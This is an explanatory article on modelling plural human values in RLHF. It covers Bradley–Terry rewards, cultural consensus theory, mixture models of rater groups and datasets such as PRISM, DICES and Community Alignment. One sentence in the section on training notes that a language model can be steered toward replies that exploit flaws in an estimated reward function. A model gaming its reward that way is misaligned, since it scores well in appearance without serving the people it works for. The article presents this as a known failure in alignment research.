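# Modelling plural human values in AI alignment: cultural consensus models and mixture models of feedback

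## Human feedback, disagreement among raters, and three ways to model it

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems act in accordance with human intentions and values. For language models, the systems behind chatbots, much of this work relies on human judgements. People compare or score a model's replies, and training makes the replies they liked more likely. These raters often disagree, sometimes because one of them has made a mistake and sometimes because they want different things from the same reply. Anyone who trains a model on their judgements therefore has to decide what the judgements measure.

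Two families of statistical models can inform that decision. Cultural consensus theory (CCT), which comes from anthropology, estimates the answers that a group of people share and how closely each person follows them. Mixture models sort people into groups with different beliefs or values when nobody has labelled the groups beforehand. Both start from a record of which rater gave which judgement on which item. A rater is a person whose judgements serve as data, and an item is a survey question, a reply to score, or a pair of replies to compare.

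### How human judgements train a language model

The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to build InstructGPT. The company hired about 40 contractors as raters, who first wrote good answers to a set of prompts. The researchers trained GPT-3, an existing language model, to imitate these answers. Next, the raters ranked sets of four to nine replies to the same prompt. A ranking of $K$ replies contains $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons, so nine replies yield 36. The researchers fitted a reward function to these comparisons, here a neural network that takes a prompt and a reply and returns a single number. Finally, they trained the language model to produce replies with high reward, with a penalty for drifting from the model trained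 by imitation.

The penalty is needed because the reward function is only an estimate. Without the penalty, training can steer the language model toward replies that score well by exploiting the estimate's flaws (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Some later methods, such as direct preference optimization, train on the comparisons without fitting a separate reward function, but the comparisons still come from the same raters and contain the same disagreements.

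The Bradley–Terry model connects rewards to comparisons. Write $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ for the rewards of two replies to the same prompt. The probability that a rater prefers A is then

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give each reply a 50% chance of being preferred, a lead of 1 gives the higher-reward reply about 73%, and a lead of 4 gives it about 98%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) likens such rewards to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. The paper describes training simulated robots and Atari-playing programs on comparisons of short video clips. Fitting the model means choosing the reward function that makes the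 recorded choices most probable, which is the one that maximises the sum of $\log \sigma(r(\text{preferred}) - r(\text{rejected}))$ over all comparisons. Adding the same constant to the reward of every reply changes none of these probabilities, so only differences in reward are identifiable, meaning that unlimited comparisons would determine them uniquely.

The formula has no term for the rater. As *Hidden Consensus* (2026) notes, standard RLHF fits a pooled model, which uses one reward function for everybody's judgements, as if they all came from one slightly inconsistent person. Under that assumption, a 60–40 split between two replies is evidence that they are nearly equal in quality, but it could just as well mean that 60% of people firmly want one reply and 40% firmly want the other. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, object that standard RLHF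 aims at an "average" preference and treats human variation as noise.

Pooling feedback from different raters can work to some extent. Ouyang and colleagues split their raters into five groups, fitted reward functions on four of them and predicted the fifth group's choices with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for raters in the training data, so a good deal of preference carried over from one rater to another. But OpenAI had selected these raters with a screening test, and even so, two of them agreed on a comparison only 72.6% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their raters and themselves, and not to "human values" in general.

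### Why raters disagree

Raters often disagree in data of this kind. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual judgements behind two public datasets in which several people had rated each pair of replies. Excluding pairs on which everyone was indifferent or nearly so, raters split over which reply was better in about 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. Modellers need to separate four sources of disagreement, because each calls for a different fix.

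Some disagreement comes from carelessness, or more broadly from answers with no preference behind them. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched the PRISM dataset for raters who had scored the same reply to the same prompt more than once, and found 44 cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points. One rater had given a chatbot's "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. The researchers judged that the rater had no real preference in 25 of these 44 cases and seemed to have misread the task in four. Christiano and colleagues had allowed for error by assuming a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, since people make mistakes even when the better of two options is obvious. That works if the errors cancel out. Ghafouri and colleagues found that they did not in a second dataset, on harmful prompts,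 where the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half.

Raters also use scales differently. Response bias is a rater's habit of using the scale in a certain way whatever the item, such as marking high or choosing the extremes. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) gives a simple example in which two raters agree about which of two replies is better, but one labels the pair "good" and "normal" and the other labels it "good" and "bad". If they had only compared the replies, their answers would have matched. Averaging raw scores gives more weight to the rater whose scores are more spread out.

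Raters can also disagree because they hold different factual beliefs. Liu and colleagues cite a PRISM prompt that asks who the president of South Africa is. One reply named Jacob Zuma, the other Cyril Ramaphosa, and the rater chose the second. A rater who thought that Zuma was still in office would have chosen the first while also wanting a true answer. Outside evidence can settle a dispute like this. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that raters who supply evidence about a fact should know about it, whereas raters who decide on behalf of a public need no expertise and should be a random or representative sample of that public.

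The disagreement that remains after accounting for error, scale use and factual belief is closest to a difference in values. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), a study of expert raters in mental health, describes their disagreement as "framework-based and normative". Most disagreements in ordinary preference data are about more mundane things. Zhang and colleagues classified samples of pairs on which raters were split, allowing several causes per pair. Reply length was a cause in 38% of the pairs from one dataset and 44% from the other, and formatting in 20% and 32%. Disputes about whether and how to refuse a request were frequent in one dataset and rare in the other. A model that looks for groups of raters in such data may well group them by whether they prefer short replies.

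Different sources of disagreement can be hard to tell apart. One rater takes "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. Each may be perfectly consistent, so repeating the question will not expose the problem, and the split looks like a conflict of values when the question needs rewording. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on disagreement among raters, separates random variation from systematic variation, which a model can learn. That distinction is useful, but it does not isolate values, because habits in using the rating scale, mistaken beliefs and private readings of a word are systematic too.

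### A running example

Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, discuss the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. Suppose a language model can give three replies: P favours broad expansion, Q favours keeping the streets open to cars, and R favours expansion with exemptions. Suppose also that there are two latent groups of raters, meaning groups that the data do not label. Group 1 has 60% of the raters, and its rewards for P, R and Q are 2, 0 and −2. Group 2 has the other 40%, and its rewards, in the same order, are −2, 0 and 2.

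Within group 1, P leads Q by 4, so a member prefers P with probability $\sigma(4) \approx 0.982$. Within group 2 the probability is $\sigma(-4) \approx 0.018$. If both groups make comparisons in proportion to their size, the share of all comparisons that favour P is

$$0.6 \times 0.982 + 0.4 \times 0.018 \approx 0.596.$$

The other pairs follow in the same way.

| Comparison | Group 1 (60%) | Group 2 (40%) | All raters pooled |
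|---|---|---|---|
| P preferred to Q | 98.2% | 1.8% | 59.6% |
| P preferred to R | 88.1% | 11.9% | 57.6% |
| R preferred to Q | 88.1% | 11.9% | 57.6% |

Hardly anyone in this population is undecided between P and Q. Yet P would also win 59.6% of comparisons if everyone gave it a reward just 0.39 higher than Q, and the two situations can't be distinguished from comparisons of P with Q unless we know who made them. Adding comparisons with R helps slightly. In a pooled model, 57.6% corresponds to a lead of about 0.31, so P should lead Q by 0.61 and win 64.9% of the time. The true figure is about five points lower. No single set of rewards fits all three rows exactly, but detecting the mismatch would take a fair amount of data.

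Real reward functions can obscure disagreement among raters even more than this arithmetic suggests. When Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry models on their two datasets, the gap in predicted reward within a pair was about as large when raters disagreed as when they agreed. This held even when they trained on every individual judgement instead of the majority's choice.

### Three things a model can estimate

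A modeller can aim at one shared answer key, at several keys or reward functions, or at the full distribution of answers.

An answer key is the set of answers that a group is assumed to share. In models with a single key, including the original form of CCT, every departure from the key counts as the result of the raters or the difficulty of the items. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, considered an anthropologist who asks people about diseases or plant names without knowing the right answers or which informants are knowledgeable. They adapted methods from test theory, which grades people against a known key, to work from the pattern of agreement alone when the key is missing. The University of Manchester's *What is Cultural Consensus Analysis?* compares this to losing the key to a test and recovering it from the answers of those who know the subject. One precedent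 was a study by the anthropologist James Boster, who asked Aguaruna informants to identify growing plants of manioc, a root crop. Those who agreed most with other people also gave the most consistent answers when he asked again.

CCT gives each rater a competence, which is how closely that rater's answers follow the key. Competence is a reasonable stand-in for knowledge when the questions are about plant names, but when they are about values it measures conformity to the group. In the running example, a single key that put P above Q would make the 40% look like raters of low competence, even though they hold their view as firmly as the majority does. *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) nonetheless fits CCT to people and language models together and treats each language model's competence as a measure of its alignment with a human consensus.

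The alternative is to allow several keys, or several reward functions. In a mixture model each rater or judgement comes from one of $K$ latent groups. For comparisons, the Bradley–Terry formula becomes

$$P(A \succ B) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k \, \sigma\big(r_k(A) - r_k(B)\big),$$

where $r_k$ is the reward function of group $k$ and $\pi_k$ is its group share, the fraction of raters who belong to it. With $K = 2$ and shares of 0.6 and 0.4, this is the calculation behind the table. Fitting the model means working backwards from the comparisons to the shares and the rewards.

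The idea goes back to the latent class model, which the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld introduced in 1950 (Agresti, 2013). His latent structure analysis starts from a survey, say of 50 yes-or-no questions, and assumes that respondents fall into a few unobserved classes. Within a class, a person's answer to one question does not help predict their answer to another, so the associations in the whole sample arise because the classes differ. CCT is closely related to this method. Romney and colleagues noted "structural identities" between the two, but they applied the mathematics to informants instead of questions.

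Modelling the distribution of answers does not require knowing who holds which view. In *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, Shapira, Xiong and Singh propose learning a collection of reward functions without any record of the raters' identities. For every pair of replies, the fraction of reward functions favouring one reply must match the fraction of raters who favoured it. In the running example, the targets would be the three percentages in the last column of the table. Zhang and colleagues instead replace each reply's single reward with a probability distribution over rewards. Their method distinguished divisive pairs from agreed ones better than standard reward models did, raising AUROC by 0.16 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. This may be enough for someone who only needs to know how contested a reply is, but it does not establish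 that the population contains two camps, or any camps.

### Three ways for a language model to be pluralistic

Once we know how people's views divide, we still have to decide what a language model should do about it. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three kinds of pluralism, each offering a different answer.

Overton pluralism is named after the Overton window, the range of policy ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time. An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers, meaning those that have suggestive evidence or that a significant part of the population agrees with. If asked about car-free streets, it would present P, R and Q together. Someone has to decide which answers count as reasonable, and deciding badly produces false balance.

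Under steerable pluralism, the model faithfully follows a perspective that the user requests. If a user asks it to prioritize access for people with limited mobility, for example, it should reason from that priority. Developers must choose which perspectives to allow, and a perspective as broad as a nationality risks stereotyping.

Distributional pluralism requires the model to give each answer as often as a chosen population does. If every rater in the running example named the reply with the highest reward, the model would argue for P in about 60% of conversations and for Q in about 40%. This suits a researcher simulating an opinion survey, but it is an odd way to advise one person. Sorensen and colleagues add that a common but harmful opinion would come up often.

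These behaviours do not correspond one-to-one with the three modelling targets, since a fitted mixture could supply viewpoints for an Overton-pluralistic reply, perspectives to steer towards, or frequencies to match. Each use also requires deciding whose judgements count, and at what level of detail. Wu and Bodhwani show why with two groups of equal size, one choosing an answer 80% of the time and the other 20%. A language model that swaps the two groups' rates still reproduces the overall rate of 50%.

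## Collecting feedback from which shared and divided views can be recovered

CCT and mixture models need data that show which answers came from the same rater. The data can be laid out as a table with a row for each rater and a column for each item, and some cells can be empty. Each rater must have answered several items. For CCT, many raters must also have answered the same items.

A random code can link a person's answers without names, as long as the rater keeps the same code throughout. In the example of the car-free streets, suppose every rater compares P with R, and then R with Q. Taken separately, each comparison splits 57.6% to 42.4%. If all raters were alike and undecided, each rater's two answers would be unrelated, and about 33% of raters would choose both P over R and R over Q. With the two groups, about 47% would, because someone who chooses P over R probably belongs to group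 1 and is therefore likely to choose R over Q. An analyst without the codes sees only the two 57.6% figures and can't tell these situations apart.

More answers per rater also make it easier to tell which group each rater belongs to. If the groups' shares and rewards are known, a rater who prefers P to R has a 92% chance of belonging to group 1. If the same rater also prefers R to Q, the chance rises to 99%.

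CCT needs shared items because two raters who never judged the same item cannot agree or disagree. Reward functions, however, score the text of a reply, so an analyst can fit them to feedback from people who judged entirely different replies. This assumes that a preference shown on one reply carries over to similar ones.

### From unlinked comparisons to a complete table

Typical preference datasets fall well short of this. Anthropic's HH ("helpful" and "harmless") dataset has 169,352 comparisons by 115 raters, with one rater per prompt and no record of who made which comparison. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports that 28 of those raters supplied most of the data. An analyst can do little with this dataset beyond fitting a pooled reward function.

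PRISM has the codes but hardly any shared items. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,500 people born in 75 countries filled in a background survey and then talked to 21 language models on subjects of their own choosing. The researchers asked each person for two conversations about anything, two about their values and two about something controversial. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the rater scored each reply and continued the conversation with their favourite. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 scored replies. Several people asked much the same thing, such as whether God exists, but they did not judge the same set of replies. PRISM can therefore support a mixture of reward functions, and its survey helps interpret the groups. To fit CCT to the conversations, someone would first have to decide which different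 replies count as the same item.

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes two sets of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. In DICES-350, 123 raters in the United States each judged all 350 conversations against 16 safety criteria, answering "yes", "no" or "unsure". In DICES-990, 173 raters in the United States and India each judged only some of the 990 conversations, but every conversation received 60 to 70 ratings.

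DICES-350 is a good dataset for estimating one answer key, testing whether one is enough, and fitting several. It also includes safety labels from experts, which can be compared with an estimated key. The experts disagreed with the majority of raters on 34% of conversations, nearly always because the experts saw a danger that the majority did not. But raters judged only the last reply in each conversation, so the data contain no choices between replies to the same prompt. Also, 350 conversations is not many for training a reward function.

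Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of the 123 raters for rushing or for giving every conversation the same label. Removing raters for uniform labels is risky when the subject is values, because a person who sincerely finds all 350 conversations safe gives the same labels as one who clicks without reading. Removing sincere raters can overstate how much the group agrees. Fitting the model with and without the suspect raters is safer, since it shows whether removing them changes the result.

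### Scores, comparisons and rankings

Kirk and colleagues asked raters to score replies by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100 but didn't show it to the raters. Scores can express how strongly a person feels, and an analyst can turn them into rankings but not the reverse. The researchers concede that scoring takes more thought, which adds noise, and that different people's scores are hard to compare. CCT models for rating scales can estimate each rater's response bias, but only if each rater has scored enough items to distinguish a generous rater from one who happened to see good replies.

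Comparisons remove the effect of generous or harsh marking, but a single choice doesn't show how strongly a person prefers one option. In a Bradley–Terry model, the size of a reward gap depends entirely on how consistently people choose, so a mild but consistent preference looks like a strong one.

Raters who rank the replies provide several comparisons after reading them once. Asking only for the best reply is quicker, but it can hide a compromise. When the Bradley–Terry rule is extended to three options, the chance of choosing each reply is proportional to $e^{r}$. In the running example, only about 12% of raters would then pick R, the expansion with exemptions, as the best, but R would come second in about 77% of full rankings. Full rankings are therefore the better choice for anyone who may later want to look for a reply that both groups can accept.

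### Who judges what, and how often

With a fixed budget, each extra rating of the same item means one fewer new item can be rated. After cleaning, DICES-350 has 36,400 overall safety ratings of only 350 conversations, whereas PRISM has 68,371 scores for about as many different replies. Broad coverage helps a reward function learn about many subjects, while cultural consensus theory (CCT) benefits from having many people rate the same items.

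A workable compromise is to draw each rater's items at random from a fairly small pool. If each person judges $n$ of $N$ items, two people share $n^2/N$ items on average, which is nearly seven when each judges 20 of 60. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), each rater judged five prompt–reply pairs from a pool of 1,761. Two raters would then share 0.014 items on average, and only about one in 70 pairs of raters would share any item, which is far too few for CCT.

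Random assignment also prevents people's interests from determining which subjects they judge. When people write their own prompts, those who care about a subject judge more replies on it. For example, Kirk and colleagues found that older people talked more about elections and travel than younger people did. An analyst who found two groups in such data would have to check whether they disagree about replies or only discuss different subjects.

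Asking the same person the same question twice shows how much of the disagreement comes from inconsistency. In the running example, 59.6% of raters choose P over Q. If the two groups are real, about 96% of raters would give the same answer when asked again. If everyone is undecided, only about 52% would. The question should be repeated after a long enough gap that raters don't remember their first answer. If most raters give the same answer both times, this shows that individuals have stable preferences, but not that they fall into groups.

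Attention tests check whether raters are reading at all. During the training of raters for the dataset that Zhang, Milli and colleagues collected, 9.4% of tasks offered only one reply relevant to the prompt. Failing such a test suggests inattention, but passing it is weak evidence that the rater holds a view firmly.

### Replies that differ on the values at issue

Even a complete table won't show a dispute if all the replies take the same side. If a language model asked about car-free streets produced only versions of P, both groups would have to choose between them by length or tone.

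Zhang, Milli and colleagues investigated how common this problem is. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples of 3,000 each from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as help with public speaking or ideas for a story, and picked one of four replies. For 70% of the requests, the replies differed along one of two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel had found in the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the other from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which stress individual autonomy. Two replies took opposite sides, the third was balanced, and the fourth was a language model's default reply. Excluding choices of the default, the researchers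 scored each choice 0, 0.5 or 1 along its dimension and averaged the scores for each person.

People in every country differed widely, but the 21 language models that answered the same requests did not. In English, the models' average scores fell almost entirely in the secular-rational and self-expression region, which contained only 41% of the human scores. The models varied more in other languages, and in Hindi some moved towards traditional and survival values. The AI judge that classified the models' replies matched human labels on 80–91% of test replies, so small differences between models mean little.

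The human results also show that people can vary a great deal without forming distinct groups. Their scores formed a single peak around the balanced position. These dimensions also explained little of the variation between countries, so sorting raters by nationality would have missed most of the disagreement.

The lack of variety in the models' replies affects the data because researchers usually obtain candidate replies by sampling one or more models independently. Sets of four replies sampled this way contained at least one traditional reply only 15% of the time on average, and at least one survival-oriented reply 30% of the time. When Zhang, Milli and colleagues instead told a single model to write four replies at once that "represent diverse values", the figures rose to 60% and 53%. They call this method negatively correlated sampling, because each kind of reply in a set makes another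 of the same kind less likely.

The difference also affected training. In one test, an AI judge picked the more traditional reply in each pair, and the researchers trained a small Llama model on these choices. When the replies were independent samples from one model, the trained model gave the more traditional reply in 49% of contests with its original version, which is no better than chance. The figure rose to 56% with PRISM's replies, which came from 21 models, and to 81% with replies written to differ. This is good evidence that uniform replies can hide a preference, but weaker evidence that the new method will reveal preferences nobody thought to look for, since the experiments covered only the two known dimensions and used an AI judge's choices.

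Making replies differ also makes the disagreement rate depend partly on how far apart the replies are, so the rate can't be used to estimate how often ordinary replies would divide people.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues used the method to build a public dataset, Community Alignment. A data-labelling company recruited its 3,603 raters from the same five countries, separately from the YouGov survey. They made 233,319 choices, each among four replies, with a median of 67 per rater. At least ten people judged the same replies to each of 2,582 prompts, so this part of the dataset can support CCT as well as mixture models. It is of little use for studying political disputes, because the researchers excluded politics, health and human rights when they generated the shared prompts. Raters could raise these subjects in their own prompts, but other people did not judge the same replies.

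### Background questions, recruitment and weighting

A model can find latent groups without knowing the raters' backgrounds. Once it has, background questions help to show who is in each group and whether the sample resembles a population. PRISM's survey asked about age, education, religion and other characteristics, and invited people to describe their values in their own words. In Community Alignment, raters explained 44% of their choices. These explanations can help to show whether a group shares a value or only a preference for short replies. More detailed profiles increase the risk that someone could identify a rater.

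PRISM's survey also contains a small table of ratings, in which all 1,500 people scored how important various kinds of behaviour are in a language model. Most agreed that factual accuracy and fluency matter, but ratings of whether the model should reflect their values averaged 54 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 26. An analyst could fit CCT to these ratings, although they cover only a few statements. The results might not apply to actual replies, since Kirk and colleagues found only weak correlations between what people said in the survey and what they valued in conversation.

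Recruitment affects the estimated group shares. If members of group 1 were twice as likely as members of group 2 to take part, they would make up 75% of the raters instead of 60%. The estimated rewards for each group would still be about right if the participants resembled the rest of their group.

Weighting can correct some of this. In Community Alignment, 69% of the Indian raters were men. Counting each woman about 1.7 times and each man about 0.7 times would restore an even balance, but would correct the group shares only as far as group membership depends on gender. Weighting can't supply the views of people who never took part. Raters for Community Alignment had to know some English, and many people over 55 needed help by video call to use the software. The researchers could not balance the sample by education, but they released a subset of 2,215 raters balanced by age, gender and ethnicity.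 PRISM has census-matched samples only for the United Kingdom and the United States.

Very active raters can distort the shares as well. One person in Community Alignment completed 249 conversations, compared with a median of 26. If every judgement counts equally, the estimate is a share of judgements rather than of people.

Kirk and colleagues simulated panels of different sizes and compositions choosing one language model for everybody. Smaller panels were more likely to choose a model that the population rated poorly, and in the United States, panels of 100 men served the population less well than representative panels of 100. The most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a rater's first choice when it was on offer. A representative panel reduces sampling error but does not settle who is entitled to be consulted.

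### Effects on the trained models

Ali and colleagues measured how several of these choices affect the finished model. Their 1,095 raters, roughly half in the United States and half in Germany, each judged five replies to prompts about gender. They rated each reply on five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, helpfulness and stereotypical bias, giving 27,375 ratings in total. Raters of the same reply gave different ratings in about 85% of cases.

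Some of this disagreement followed demographic lines. The paper reports that men rated replies "18% less toxic" than women did, but the figure is an odds ratio of 0.82, which means that if half of the women rated a reply as toxic, about 45% of the men would. The odds of a higher rating for emotional awareness were 44% higher for Black than for White participants, and 27% higher for conservatives than for liberals. Yet people within each demographic group also disagreed a good deal, so demographic labels are a poor substitute for latent groups. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was between 0.33 and 0.44 for toxicity ratings within these groups.

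The researchers then trained seven language models on feedback from different groups, and another AI model scored the results from 0 to 1. Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered toxicity by 0.035. Emotional awareness was 0.049 higher with liberal than with conservative feedback, and 0.046 higher with White than with Black feedback. These effects are small, and the differences in emotional awareness depend on how the scoring model measures it.

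Changing the treatment of the ratings had larger effects.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity from the untrained model |
|---|---|
| All ratings, five points | −0.242 |
| All ratings, reduced to three points | −0.225 |
| Ratings reduced to two points, neutral answers dropped | −0.198 |
| Average rating for each reply | −0.229 |
| Majority rating for each reply | −0.158 |
| One rater's answer for each reply | −0.146 |
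| Only replies on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

The five-point scale produced a reduction 22% larger than the two-point scale did. But every rater had answered on five points, and Ali and colleagues merged the categories afterwards. The result shows that discarding detail made the reduction smaller, and a survey that asked people a yes-or-no question from the start might give a different result.

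Keeping all ratings reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. Part of the difference may come from having more data, which is especially likely for the last row because raters seldom agreed completely. More data can't be the whole explanation, because averaging also leaves one rating per reply and did almost as well as keeping everything. An average retains some influence from the minority, but the minority can't be identified from it, so averaging may be good enough for reducing toxicity while making it impossible to recover the groups. It is best to store the individual ratings and combine them later if necessary.

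### Matching data to models

The format of the data limits which models an analyst can reasonably fit. Even with a suitable format, the analyst needs a separate proof that the groups are identifiable.

| Data format | Example | Models it can support | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons without rater codes, one rater per prompt | HH | Pooled reward function | Nothing links a person's answers |
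| Many answers per item, without rater codes | DICES with the codes removed | Distribution of answers to each item | Cannot show whether the same people disagree each time |
| Coded scores on prompts that raters wrote themselves | PRISM conversations | Pooled reward function or mixture of reward functions | Almost no shared items for CCT |
| Coded ratings, few per person and little overlap | Ali and colleagues | Pooled reward function, or one for each demographic group | Too few answers to sort people into latent groups reliably |
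| Coded choices among replies, with some shared prompts | Community Alignment | Mixture of reward functions; one or several answer keys for the shared prompts | Shared prompts avoid politics |
| Coded categorical answers, many raters per item | DICES-350 (complete), DICES-990 (with gaps) | One or several answer keys | No choices between replies to the same prompt |
| Coded ratings on a scale, with items that everyone answered | PRISM survey | One or several answer keys, with response bias | Few items, and only general statements |

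## Estimating one shared answer key from agreement

Romney and colleagues' 1986 model estimates a missing answer key from how often raters agree. People who know an answer give the same one, while people who are guessing give different ones. Two raters who often match therefore probably both know a good deal, and someone who rarely matches anybody is probably guessing.

The model applies to questions with a fixed number of options, $L$, one of which is in the answer key. Rater $i$ has a competence $D_i$ between 0 and 1, the probability of knowing the key's answer to a question. A rater who doesn't know picks an option at random, so the probability of giving the key's answer is

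$$D_i + \frac{1 - D_i}{L}.$$

If each question has five options, a rater with a competence of 0.7 knows 70% of the answers and guesses a fifth of the rest correctly, for a total of 76%. On questions about values, "knowing" an answer only means agreeing with the group's key.

### Three assumptions

The model assumes a common truth: one answer key applies to every rater. The two groups in the car-free streets example violate this assumption. If one member of each group said whether P is better than Q, their answers would match about 3.5% of the time. Under the model, two raters with competences between 0 and 1 must match at least 50% of the time, which is the rate for random guessing.

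The second assumption is local independence. Once we know the key and the raters' competences, one rater's mistake on a question should not help us predict whether another rater also gets it wrong. Raters who copy from each other or share a misconception break this assumption.

The final assumption is that all questions are equally difficult, so a rater has the same competence on each. This is rarely true, but Romney and colleagues report that even fairly large differences in difficulty did little harm in simulations. They still warn against putting much faith in the inferred answer to any particular question, because that question may be unlike the others.

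The basic derivation also assumes that raters have no response bias when they guess. If two people who know nothing each guess "true" 80% of the time, they will match on 68% of true–false questions, and the model will give each a competence of 0.6. For questions with two options, measuring agreement by covariance instead of matches avoids this problem.

### From matches to competences

Two raters can give the same answer in three ways. Both know it, with probability $D_iD_j$. One knows it and the other guesses it, with probability $D_i(1-D_j)/L + D_j(1-D_i)/L$. Or neither knows it and both guess the same option, right or wrong, with probability $(1-D_i)(1-D_j)/L$. Adding these together and simplifying gives

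$$P(\text{match}) = D_iD_j + \frac{1 - D_iD_j}{L}.$$

The answer key does not appear in this formula, so we can use it without knowing any answers. If $M_{ij}$ is the observed fraction of questions on which raters $i$ and $j$ match, solving for the product of their competences gives the match rate corrected for guessing:

$$M^*_{ij} = \frac{L M_{ij} - 1}{L - 1} \approx D_iD_j.$$

With four options, for example, a match rate of 67% becomes 0.56. That could mean competences of 0.7 and 0.8, or 0.56 and 1, and two raters alone can't tell us which. A third rater provides two more products, which gives three equations for three unknowns. Multiplying the two that involve rater 1 and dividing by the third leaves

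$$D_1 = \sqrt{\frac{M^*_{12}\,M^*_{13}}{M^*_{23}}}.$$

Three raters are therefore the minimum. $N$ raters provide $N(N-1)/2$ equations for $N$ competences, so 10 raters provide 45 equations for 10 unknowns. With a limited number of questions, the match rates contain random error, so no set of competences satisfies all the equations exactly. Romney and colleagues choose the competences that minimize the sum of $(M^*_{ij} - D_iD_j)^2$ over all pairs. This is a factor analysis in which competence is the single factor that explains why some pairs agree more than others. Tests of the model check whether this one factor is enough.

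Some applications estimate competence more roughly. *Carefully Considering Culture* takes the first eigenvector of the correlations between respondents, takes the absolute values of its entries, and divides them by their 99th percentile. These scores are relative to the most typical respondents in the sample, so a score of 0.8 does not mean that someone knows 80% of the answers. Because the signs are removed, a respondent who consistently opposes the consensus can also receive a high score.

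### From competences to an answer key

Once we have the competences, Bayes' theorem gives the probability of each possible answer. Romney and colleagues illustrate this with two raters whose competences are 0.8 and 0.2, so they answer true–false questions correctly 90% and 60% of the time. Before seeing their answers, we consider "true" and "false" equally likely. The probability that both raters say "true" is $0.9 \times 0.6 = 0.54$ if the correct answer is "true" and $0.1 \times 0.4 = 0.04$ if it is "false". If both say "true", the probability that they are right is therefore $0.54/(0.54 + 0.04) \approx 0.93$. If they disagree, the more competent rater is right with probability 0.86.

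With more raters the calculation amounts to a weighted vote. For true–false questions, each rater's vote has the weight

$$w_i = \ln\frac{1 + D_i}{1 - D_i},$$

and the answer with the larger total weight goes into the key. The weight is the logarithm of the rater's chance of being right divided by their chance of being wrong. It is 0 for someone who only guesses, and grows without limit as competence approaches 1.

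A competent rater can therefore overturn a majority. A rater with a competence of 0.9 has a weight of 2.94, and one with a competence of 0.3 has a weight of 0.62. If the first rater says "true" and two raters with a competence of 0.3 say "false", the probability of "true" is 0.85. With four such raters saying "false", the probability is 0.62, and with five it falls to 0.46, so the model favours "false". But when people disagree about values, the raters with the largest weights are those who agree most with everyone else, so weighting can give a minority less influence than an ordinary vote would.

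### Four students and forty questions

To test the method on questions with known answers, Romney and colleagues gave 40 true–false general-knowledge questions to 41 students at the University of California, Irvine. They worked through the calculation for four of the students, two strong and two weak. The table compares each pair's corrected match rate with the product of the two students' estimated competences.

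| Students | Matches out of 40 | Corrected match rate | Product of estimated competences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 5 | 27 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| 2 and 9 | 25 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| 2 and 29 | 22 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 5 and 9 | 34 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| 5 and 29 | 21 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 9 and 29 | 23 | 0.15 | 0.09 |

The fit is good, though an estimate from only three students would have been unreliable. Applying the three-rater formula to students 2, 5 and 9 gives student 9 a competence of 0.71, but applying it to students 5, 9 and 29 gives 1.45, which is impossible. The second calculation divides by the match rate of 0.05 between students 5 and 29, and one more match between them would have doubled it.

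The estimates from all four students are close to those from the full sample and from the true answers.

| Student | Competence from these four | Competence from all 41 | Competence from the true key | Correct answers out of 40 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 27 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 36 | 3.04 |
| 9 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 36 | 2.02 |
| 29 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 25 | 0.26 |

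Student 5's weight almost exactly equals the other three weights combined. If student 5 had answered "false" and everyone else "true", the probability of "true" would have been 0.5001, but this combination never occurred.

The weighted vote recovered 37 of the 40 answers. A simple vote would have been right on all 30 questions with a majority, so weighting helped only with the other ten, on which the students split two against two. It got seven of these right, whereas breaking the ties by coin toss would get five right on average, so weighting improved on majority vote by about two questions. Students 5 and 9 each got 36 answers right alone, only one fewer than the weighted vote.

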